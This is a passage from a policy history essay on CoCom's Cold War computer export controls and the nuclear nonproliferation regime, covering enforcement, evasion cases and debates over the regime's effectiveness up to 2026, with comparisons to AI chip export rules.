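CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia later brought the total to 17. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, the founders may never have put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and each carried them out through its own law. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would then have to defend the embargo in public.

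CoCom's members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, such as jet engines and computers, and was divided into Lists I, II and III. Members could sell goods on List I only with CoCom's permission, and goods on List II only in limited quantities. They could sell goods on List III freely but had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale.

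When a firm wanted to sell an embargoed item, its government asked the other members for an exception. Delegates met every week, and a single objection blocked the sale. They approved nearly all requests, refusing 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. It also filed about half of the requests, probably because its firms led the world in computers.

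The low refusal rate understates the effect of the veto, since governments often settled difficult cases privately or never submitted them. A government could declare a "national interest" exception and sell despite a refusal, but members did this only about 12 times in 30 years. Delay was a more common complaint. CoCom's rules called for an answer within 18 days. The Americans often missed this deadline, and some foreign officials and businessmen suspected them of holding up competitors on purpose. French officials saw commercial motives on all sides, and one summed up the attitude as "I shall prevent you from selling it until I acquire the product too."

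### What held the members together

At first, American aid gave Western European countries a reason to comply with CoCom's embargo. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc could lose its aid. No president ever cut off aid under the act, and CoCom's exceptions gave presidents a convenient reason not to. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the American aid.

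CoCom outlived this leverage by almost 40 years, so aid cannot be the whole explanation. Members also feared the Soviet Union, and Casey adds that the committee showed each government what its neighbours were refusing to sell, which made its own lost sales easier to justify. Access to American technology mattered too. The United States required foreign buyers to get its permission before reselling American goods, and it could cut off firms that broke the rules. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 study by the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body, explains that allies accepted this rule while the United States was the only source of many advanced products. They objected more as their own industries caught up, and Britain, France and Canada passed laws to protect their firms from the rule.

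The allies resisted a broad embargo from early on. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, but European pressure helped cut it to 170 by August 1954. American officials often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, whereas the Europeans, who depended more on trade, wanted to withhold only goods with a clear military use.

The sharpest early split among members was over China. During the Korean War, they restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, a gap that diplomats called the "China differential". Britain had recognised the communist government in 1950 to protect its business interests, and it traded with China through Hong Kong. The stricter list for China was also hard to enforce, because the Soviet Union could buy goods on the looser terms and pass them on. In 1957 Britain announced that it would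 drop the differential, and the other allies soon did the same, except for the United States, which kept a total embargo on China until 1971.

### Setting a speed limit

CoCom first restricted computers in 1958. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how members were still arguing about the reasons for the restrictions ten years later. The American delegate warned that computers could improve the yield of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. The British delegate answered that communist countries also needed them for censuses and geological surveys. Both were right, because the same machine could do all of these jobs. Britain was also paying about half the cost of its private sector's research on high-performance computers, and its manufacturers needed customers.

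According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States compromised to keep Britain engaged in CoCom, letting it sell its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling the faster ones. By the 1980s the main measure of performance was the "processing data rate", in millions of bits per second, which combined a computer's speed with the length of the numbers it handled. TPP, the measure in today's chip rules, combines speed and number length in much the same way.

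The technical limits determined how many governments had to agree to a sale. At the bottom of the scale, a member could approve an export alone and report it afterwards. In the middle, it had to notify the others 30 days before shipment or request an approval that they normally gave. At the top, it needed unanimous consent.

American officials sometimes considered more than a computer's speed. In September 1975 they refused to let the manufacturer Burroughs sell China its B-7700 computer, which had many possible uses. In October 1976 they approved the Cyber 172, a similarly sophisticated machine, because the Chinese buyer wanted it only to process seismic data from offshore oil exploration. The seller was the French subsidiary of the American company Control Data, and France had pressed hard for the licence.

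The two sides spent months negotiating how to check that the Cyber 172 was used only for oil work. China refused on-site inspections. Washington proposed restricting the computer's use for at least three years after installation, but the buyer would not accept this. They agreed that a company technician would stay for 18 months, with restricted access to the machine, and might visit later. The computer arrived in September 1979, more than four years after the licence application. The technician was a fairly weak safeguard, since a computer of this kind could run for many years after he left.

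### When fast machines became ordinary

Any fixed limit covered more and more ordinary machines as computers improved. A 1984 news report, *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, describes how CoCom raised its ceiling for exports by half, to a processing data rate of 48. This probably freed some versions of IBM's 4300 family of business computers. In the same agreement, CoCom widened the embargo on designs and blueprints. Combining the two changes made sense because a finished computer goes out of date within a few years, while knowing how to make one helps a buyer build the next.

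Supercomputer controls had the same problem. In 1991 a panel of the National Academies called the fixed thresholds obsolete and proposed an index that would rise with the state of the art. The National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) observed that leading-edge computing technologies became mainstream within a few years of their introduction.

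Personal computers were even harder to control. By the late 1980s, factories in several countries outside CoCom were making large numbers of copies of IBM's desktop machines. In July 1989 the US Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement on desktop computers of the IBM PC AT class, a design from 1984, because Soviet-bloc buyers could get equivalents elsewhere. The Pentagon objected. By then the requirement was mostly diverting sales from American firms to other suppliers.

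An export threshold that rises with the market can preserve a lead, but it eventually allows the export of computers powerful enough for the dangerous uses it was meant to prevent. American scientists designed the first hydrogen bombs with computers far slower than those CoCom released from control in 1984. AI chip limits, such as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, pose the same problem.

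### Soviet copying, buying and theft

The Soviet Union could design good computers. Its BESM-6, from the mid-1960s, performed about a million operations a second. But the country built only a few hundred of them, and its different computer models could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved the problem of incompatibility in 1964 with the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that ran the same software.

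At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to build its own family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, mainly to use the large stock of programs already written for IBM's machines. Its Eastern European allies later helped. Some leading Soviet designers objected that copying would tie the country to a design already several years old. The first of the new computers went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM announced the successor to the System/360.

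Soviet agencies also sought Western technology directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) summarised CIA disclosures that put computers first among the areas where the agency expected greater Soviet efforts. Better evidence came from a Soviet intelligence officer, code-named Farewell, who in 1981 gave France papers describing the acquisition programme. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, another chapter of the 1987 study, reports their contents. From 1976 to 1980 the programme fully met more than 3,500 requests from Soviet industry for equipment or documents, about half of the total. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of the items they acquired in the West were under export control, and that the defence and aviation industry ministries, which benefited most, had saved the equivalent of $800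 million in research costs. The study points out that the officials who compiled these figures had reason to exaggerate their success.

Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler, at one point reportedly had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States to buy goods for the Soviet Union. In 1983 he tried to send it seven large VAX computers, which were useful for designing microchips. Swedish and West German officials seized many of the parts, but some got through. Western intelligence officials nevertheless considered espionage, which export controls do little to stop, more valuable to the Soviet Union than smuggling.

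### How much of the lag came from the embargo?

The National Academies estimated in 1987 that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technologies and was not catching up. Some commentators credit CoCom for this lag. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite constant complaints at the time. The lag is weak evidence that CoCom worked, because the Soviet economy had serious problems of its own.

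The embargo made Western computers scarcer and more expensive. Soviet institutes could not simply order the fastest models or the spare parts and maintenance they needed, and smugglers like Mueller charged for their services. The embargo also made copying more attractive by limiting the alternatives. With normal trade, the Soviet planners of 1967 might have bought IBM computers or a licence to make them.

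The technology that did arrive spread slowly because of Soviet planning. Factory managers often ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their short-term production quotas. Secrecy isolated laboratories from one another and from the bureaus that used their results, so teams repeated each other's work and failed to catch each other's errors. Copying also had a built-in delay, and the National Academies thought that dependence on outdated Western equipment, particularly in computing, might have widened the gap with the West.

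Two comparisons suggest that planning mattered more than the controls. First, controls were strictest on military goods, yet the weapons Soviet forces used were often as modern as Western ones. The armed forces had first claim on money, scientists and stolen documents, ahead of civilian factories. This comparison is imperfect, since Western weapons often used older electronics than the commercial market offered. Second, Western governments approved the sale of semiconductor plants and some advanced computers to the Soviet Union during the thaw of the early 1970s, but the gap remained.

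CoCom probably added some years to a lag that would have existed anyway, though nobody has measured how many. The 1987 panel doubted that more Western technology would let the Soviet Union close the gap substantially, provided the West kept innovating quickly. That condition matters for anyone applying the CoCom precedent to China, because an embargo on a country that turns technology into products efficiently could have quite different results.

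### What the controls cost American firms

For the same 1987 study, the consultant William Finan estimated that national security controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 (*Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*).

| Component | Billions of dollars, 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
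| Paperwork and compliance | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Value of licences refused | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

Almost two thirds of the total was lost trade with Western countries, which the controls were not meant to restrict. American firms needed licences for many sales to allies, and foreign buyers who disliked the delays and the resale rules could turn to a Japanese or European supplier. In Finan's sample of 1,600 licences, low-grade items going to other CoCom members made up nearly half of the value. Those members could sell items of that grade to the Soviet bloc without seeking permission.

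The $5.9 billion estimate depends heavily on data from one industry, analytic instruments. Finan estimated that export controls cost that industry 7 to 12% of its sales, based on how exports changed when the United States loosened and then tightened its rules. He assumed a 10% loss for individually licensed exports to CoCom countries and a higher rate for some other destinations. He assumed half the rate for exports under bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, and a tenth for exports that needed no application. Replacing the 10% with 7 to 12% would give a range of about $4.1 billion to $7.1 billion. The job figure is the $7.3 billion of lost exports multiplied by 25,800 jobs per billion.

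Finan considered the total conservative because it left out small firms that gave up exporting and long-term damage to customer relations. But it also counts some money twice, because it adds lost profits and research spending to the lost sales that would have paid for them. The figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is how he described his method.

The Pentagon disputed the study's conclusions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle dismissed the panel as "largely interested parties" because it included business executives. The panel also included a former defence secretary and Bobby Ray Inman, the former deputy CIA director who had released a 1982 report on a "hemorrhage" of technology to the Soviet bloc. Pentagon studies estimated that without the controls the United States would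 have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to match Soviet advances. The panel questioned these figures, and the Pentagon declined to supply the data behind them. Neither side could clearly show whether the benefits of the controls exceeded their costs.

Closer agreement with the allies would have avoided much of the cost of the controls without ending the embargo. A later National Academies panel found that industry's complaints stemmed almost entirely from rules that the United States imposed alone.

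### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computerised controllers. CoCom embargoed such advanced machines, so Toshiba Machine described a simpler model in its licence application. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

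A Japanese employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and took serious action only in 1987, under American pressure. By then the Pentagon was blaming the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. A 1988 U.S. law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and stopped most federal purchases from the parent companies. Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports, and Norway tightened its controls.

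The United States used access to its market to enforce rules that CoCom could not enforce. The sanctions probably made other companies more careful, but they also angered Japan, where many suspected American politicians of using the case to hurt a competitor.

The military damage is uncertain. Precisely cut propellers make less noise, so the machines may well have helped quiet Soviet submarines. But quieter Soviet submarines had begun to appear in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. The American naval officer John Walker had also been selling the Soviet Union secrets that revealed how easily the US Navy could track Soviet submarines.

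The case still shows why a leak of even a few units matters more for some goods than for others. The National Academies thought that a few smuggled units of most products would have little military value because they were so hard to copy. They made an exception for "keystone" equipment, where a few pieces let a country produce other goods in quantity. Propeller milling machines and machines for making advanced chips are keystone equipment, but a single AI chip is not.

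### Why CoCom dissolved

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom members agreed to stop granting exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. CoCom relaxed its rules for China at the end of 1985, letting members approve many more sales there on their own. It cut the industrial list sharply in 1990, as communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. In 1991, a National Academies panel proposed shortening the list further and presuming approval for civilian sales whose use members could verify.

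The collapse of the Soviet Union later that year removed the main reason for the embargo. Many allies now wanted to bring Russia into the world economy and saw CoCom as an obstacle. American officials were ambivalent. Cooperation had depended on a shared enemy, and Wolf argues in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* that this condition has partly returned since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. CoCom had also grown weaker as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore began supplying technology without joining it.

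The members agreed in 1993 to dissolve CoCom, and it closed on 31 March 1994. They kept its control lists in force, but each government decided alone what to license. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996 and included Russia, did not restore the veto that CoCom members had held over each other's sales.

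## Evasion, repair and the measured effect of the nuclear regime, 1979 to 2026

In 1991, the year CoCom lost its main purpose, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had spent most of the previous decade trying to build a bomb. The IAEA and the supplier governments rewrote their rules in response, as the suppliers had after India's test in 1974. The nuclear regime, meaning the treaty, the inspections and the suppliers' lists, has grown mostly by repairing rules some years after a state got around them. Scholars still disagree about whether these rules explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

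### Iraq and the repairs of the 1990s

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed its French-built research reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Hiding this from the IAEA was fairly easy, because under a standard safeguards agreement inspectors visit only the material and sites that a government has declared. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, they regularly checked reactor fuel in a few buildings while Iraqi scientists worked on the weapons programme in others nearby. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when the Security Council let special teams search wherever they liked. In the 1990s the IAEA also learned of secret plutonium extraction in Romania and North Korea, according to Robichaud's essay in Asterisk.

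The suppliers' trigger list had failed as well. Iraqi buyers mostly avoided the specialised nuclear equipment on it and bought general industrial goods, many of them from Western firms that either had a valid licence or did not need one. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which had not held a full meeting between 1978 and 1991, agreed on a second list of about 65 dual-use items, such as precision machine tools and certain very strong metals. These items do not trigger safeguards, because that would mean IAEA inspections at ordinary factories, such as car plants. Instead, the exporter's government has to judge whether the buyer might use the item for a bomb. If it refuses the sale, it tells the other members, who are supposed to consult it before approving a similar one.

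At the same meeting the suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. They would sell trigger-list goods to a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if all its peaceful nuclear activities were under inspection. This closed the gap that the 1978 guidelines had left for buyers outside the treaty. The condition would not have stopped Iraq, which had accepted full-scope safeguards but lied about its nuclear activities.

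The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, was the repair that did address Iraq's method. Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must report things such as uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces. A few microscopic particles can show that someone has enriched uranium in a building, and to what level.

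In 1992 the IAEA had also moved up the deadline for reporting new plants. Under the old rule, a government had to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build most of an enrichment plant without telling anyone. Under the new rule, called modified Code 3.1, a government must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. The Additional Protocol, however, is voluntary. About 140 states have it in force, but a government that plans to cheat has an obvious reason not to adopt it.

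### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The next failure involved private sellers. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that served a European uranium enrichment company. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through hundreds or thousands in sequence. Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT, used centrifuges to make material for its own bomb.

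From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They spread the work across many countries and made some parts in places with weak export laws. One workshop was in Malaysia, which belonged to no supplier group and had no general law on strategic exports until 2010. This exposed a limit of every supplier group, whose members can license only their own exports. When Khan began, a handful of industrial countries made nearly all the relevant goods, but by 2000 other countries also made many of the components.

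American and British intelligence services had been watching Khan's network for some years. In October 2003, officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme in December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every member of the United Nations to outlaw private dealing in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to run effective controls on exports, transit and brokering. The resolution binds even states that never signed the NPT, including India, Israel and Pakistan. The Council imposed these obligations in one vote instead of through a long negotiation, and some governments complained that its fifteen members had legislated for all 191 UN member states. Compliance has been patchy.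 A committee collects reports and offers help, but it cannot punish a country that passes a law without assigning anyone to enforce it.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. When the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before its three months' notice ran out. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it then froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

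The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and has tested five more since.

Nobody has found an adequate answer to withdrawal from the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea from 2006 and tightened them repeatedly, but the country kept its weapons. In 2009 the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the treaty, and it encouraged suppliers to write contracts that let them demand their equipment back. Both ideas are sensible, although a supplier would have trouble recovering a reactor from a country that has just built a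 nuclear weapon. NPT members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and their review conferences have usually avoided the question.

The failure in Iraq could be fixed by technical means, because inspectors had been looking in too few places. In North Korea, inspectors detected the problem within months of arriving, but there was no penalty that the other powers were willing to impose and that North Korea was unwilling to bear. War would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

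### The exemption for India

India, whose 1974 test had led to the founding of the NSG, remained outside the treaty and tested weapons again in 1998. Under the full-scope rule of 1992 it could buy almost no reactors or uranium abroad. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change this. The United States amended its own law and then asked the NSG for an exemption, which required every member's consent.

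Several small countries resisted, notably Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. After heavy American pressure, the NSG approved the exemption on 6 September 2008. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under inspection, sign an Additional Protocol, follow the group's export rules and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It placed 14 of its 22 power reactors on the civilian list. The other eight remained outside inspection, as did its nuclear weapons.

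Supporters argued that India was never going to disarm, that it had not sold bomb technology to others, and that some inspections were better than none. They were probably right on all three points. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. They also worried about the precedent. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had given up weapons programmes or ambitions and accepted full inspections, and India now got much the same access to nuclear trade while keeping its arsenal.

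Until 2008, a country had to accept the treaty's obligations, or at least equivalent inspections, to get access. Afterwards, a country with enough strategic value could get access without them. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, but China sold it two more reactors, saying that they were covered by a contract from before China joined the NSG in 2004. When India applied to join the NSG in 2016, China blocked it and insisted on NPT membership. The suppliers had partly restored the old rule in 2011 by making treaty membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology.

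### The forecasts of 1963

If the treaty worked, fewer states have nuclear weapons than would have without it. The evidence usually cited is President Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. That warning was based on a secret study by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, which can be checked more closely because Asterisk lists all eight countries that he thought might have the bomb by 1973.

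| Named in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Built one in 1967 and has never confirmed it |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 and weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, gave them up in 1989 |
| Sweden | Ended its weapons research in the 1960s, ratified the NPT in 1970 |
| Australia | Considered a bomb, ratified in 1973 |
| West Germany | Ratified in 1975 |
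| Japan | Studied the option, ratified in 1976 |

Only two of the eight had a bomb by 1973, though four eventually acquired one. The study's list omitted Pakistan and North Korea, which both acquired one later. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. After India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the means and motive to follow, again overestimating how many would.

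These forecasts are a poor baseline for measuring the treaty's effect. The forecasters mostly counted the countries that would be able to build a bomb and assumed they would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted building nuclear weapons once it had the physical ability. With only three or four nuclear powers to go on, it was natural to infer that others would do the same, but many capable states held back. The gap between forecast and outcome does not show why they did, and some, such as Sweden, had largely decided against the bomb before the treaty existed.

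### A statistical test

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is one of the more careful attempts to isolate the treaty's effect. It uses annual data on countries from 1970 to 2000 to test whether ratifying the NPT made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The main difficulty in measuring the treaty's effect is self-selection. A state that does not want a bomb loses little by joining, so members would pursue weapons less often than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. Controlling for wealth, rivals and alliances helps only partly, because the data do not record a government's intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu inferred these indirectly, using states' records of joining treaties to estimate how inclined each state was to make such commitments. After they accounted for that inclination, membership was still associated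 with a substantially lower likelihood of pursuing weapons.

How much this matters depends on how rare such programmes are. By common counts, roughly ten states began to pursue a bomb between 1970 and 2000. That period covers about 5,000 country-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per country per year. Suppose, for illustration, that a state outside the treaty has a 0.4% chance of starting a programme each year and that membership halves it. Then 150 members would start 9 programmes over 30 years instead of 18. The effect would be very hard to detect in any single country, but it would account for a good part of the gap between the forecasts and today's nine nuclear-armed states.

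The adjustment for self-selection may well be incomplete. India, for example, has joined many other treaties but stayed out of this one because of its views on nuclear weapons, which its general treaty record would not reveal. Comparing members with non-members also creates a bias in the other direction, because it misses any benefit that both receive. A neighbour's promise to forgo nuclear weapons makes a state safer whether or not that state joins.

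This kind of research also relies on uncertain dates for the beginning and end of weapons programmes, a criticism Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan made in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009). With only about ten cases, moving two or three of the dates can change a result.

### Alliances, coercion and lack of interest

Other scholars give most of the credit to factors outside the treaty. Sagan's review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), separates the ability to build a bomb from the demand for one. Dozens of countries have had reactors, engineers and money, and most never began a weapons programme. For a country with no serious enemy, or with a strong ally, a bomb is expensive and likely to frighten the neighbours. The treaty may simply have formalised a preference these countries already had for not building one.

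The historian Francis Gavin, in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), credits the United States with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that this was a central aim of American strategy from early in the Cold War, and that the treaty was one of many tools Washington used, along with security guarantees, sanctions, threats to abandon allies, and sometimes plans for preventive attack.

South Korea supports Gavin's argument, because it was restrained mainly by American leverage. In the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops, President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and the financing of South Korea's power reactors, and Park cancelled it in January 1976. American leverage was also the main restraint on Taiwan,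 which had ratified the NPT in 1970 but twice had to halt suspicious work under American pressure, in the 1970s and again in 1988.

But the treaty made that leverage easier to use. After South Korea ratified it in 1975, while under pressure, American officials could object to a broken promise as well as to a policy they disliked. Robichaud treats guarantees, controls and threats as reinforcing one another. He also thinks a fourth factor, the norm against acquiring the bomb, may matter more than any of them. The norm is the hardest of the four to measure, and its effect is difficult to separate from that of a treaty that 191 states have joined.

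### A cartel of superpowers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), explain how two enemies could run such a system together. In their account, the regime works like a cartel. A nuclear weapon makes a small state more independent of both superpowers, so each superpower gains if no small state has one, including its own allies. Each might still be tempted to let a useful ally arm, and Coe and Vaynman model when the superpowers can resist this temptation.

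A simple repeated game, much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's own model, shows the logic. Say that letting an ally arm is worth *g* to a superpower in each period, and that it loses *c* in each period in which the other side does the same, with *c* larger than *g*. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one cheats, it gains *g* once, and from then on both let their allies arm, which leaves each with *g* − *c* per period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a superpower gives to the next period compared with this one. Cheating does not pay as long as

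*g* + δ(*g* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≤ 0, which simplifies to *g* ≤ δ*c*.

So the superpowers keep colluding if they care enough about the future and if each fears nuclear weapons in the hands of the other's allies more than it values them in the hands of its own. This fits the treaty's drafting history, in which Moscow gave up its objections once Washington had dropped the plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force.

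In this account, joining is worthwhile for most smaller states because they get civilian technology and some assurance about their neighbours. The superpowers coerce the few that would still prefer a bomb, but they can tolerate an exception where the downsides of coercion would be too great, as with Israel or, later, India. If the model is right, the regime depends less on the text of the treaty than on whether the great powers still agree about whom to stop. This is worrying in 2026 because they openly disagree about Iran.

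### Could states have built centrifuges anyway?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the other half of the regime, the suppliers' lists. His article *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines centrifuge development in 20 countries. Most programmes that produced a working centrifuge did so without foreign help, and some needed only small teams and budgets.

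The best-known example is Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union captured in 1945 and put to work on centrifuges. After his release he went to the University of Virginia, where he rebuilt the machine between 1958 and 1960, largely from memory. It was primitive by later standards but good enough for a weapons programme. Many ordinary workshops can now make precision parts that were exotic in 1960. A centrifuge plant that can enrich enough uranium for a few bombs a year is also small and uses little electricity, so it is hard to spot from outside.

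Kemp concludes that export controls cannot stop a moderately industrial state from building a nuclear weapon if it really wants one. They can push it towards a simpler design and delay it by some years. If most such states have no bomb, it must be mainly because they do not want one, and governments should focus on influencing what states want.

One reply is that the states that tried have struggled. Even with Khan's help, Iran took 19 years to get from centrifuge designs in 1987 to its first low-enriched uranium in 2006. Iraq had no working plant by 1991. Libya bought nearly everything it needed but never got it running. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), blames bad management by rulers who tend to bully their scientists and reward political loyalty. This partly supports Kemp, since the obstacle was not a lack of parts. But it also suggests that the successful programmes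 he cites, many of them in advanced industrial countries, are a poor guide to what Libya could have done alone.

Studies of foreign help support the opposite conclusion. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) finds that countries which received sensitive assistance, such as help with an enrichment plant, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If such help speeds up a programme, withholding it should slow the programme down.

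Delay is also worth more than Kemp's conclusion implies, because governments change, and so do their reasons for wanting a bomb. Brazil developed its own centrifuges in the 1980s, but its elected governments then settled the rivalry with Argentina and accepted inspections. Controls also push buyers into illicit markets, where intelligence services can watch them. The West found out about Libya's nuclear program this way. Kemp's narrower claim, that the lists have delayed more than they have prevented, holds up fairly well against these objections. It would apply to AI chips only if China could develop its own production as readily as Zippe rebuilt his centrifuge, and a leading chip factory is far harder to copy.

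### The end of New START

In Article VI, the nuclear states promised to negotiate disarmament as their half of the bargain. The main evidence that they were keeping that promise was New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, which expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

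New START had been failing for some time before it expired. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both sides said they would respect the treaty's numerical limits (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to those limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*), but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

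The United States justified letting the treaty lapse by pointing to China's growing arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" (RFE/RL, 2026). This is a fair reason to want a broader treaty, but a weak one for refusing a free extension of the old limits while negotiating it. Talks had still not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, as Blinova (2026) wrote for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

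### The third failed conference

The treaty's members met in New York in the spring of 2026 for their five-yearly review and, for the third time running, could not agree on a final document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts in four weeks, each meant to spread the dissatisfaction evenly among the members.

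Delegates removed most of the drafts' content, including a call for a successor to New START, criticism of states that are expanding their arsenals, references to North Korea's weapons, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That principle was the old answer to India's complaint about a permanent nuclear privilege.

Even this thin text failed over one paragraph, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Viet did not put the document to a decision. A fallback proposal to adopt only the parts on improving the review process also failed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked it. The American delegate said Iran had held the treaty's members "hostage" and suggested that the review conferences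 might no longer be relevant. Iran's delegate answered that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked his country, and accused the Western nuclear powers of ignoring their own duty to disarm.

The treaty's obligations continue with or without a final document, and no state has left the treaty because of a failed conference. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015 and 2022 also broke down over a single regional issue. Viet may therefore have been too gloomy in calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime", as reported in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031, and the dispute over Iran could do much more damage before then.

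### Iran and the missing uranium

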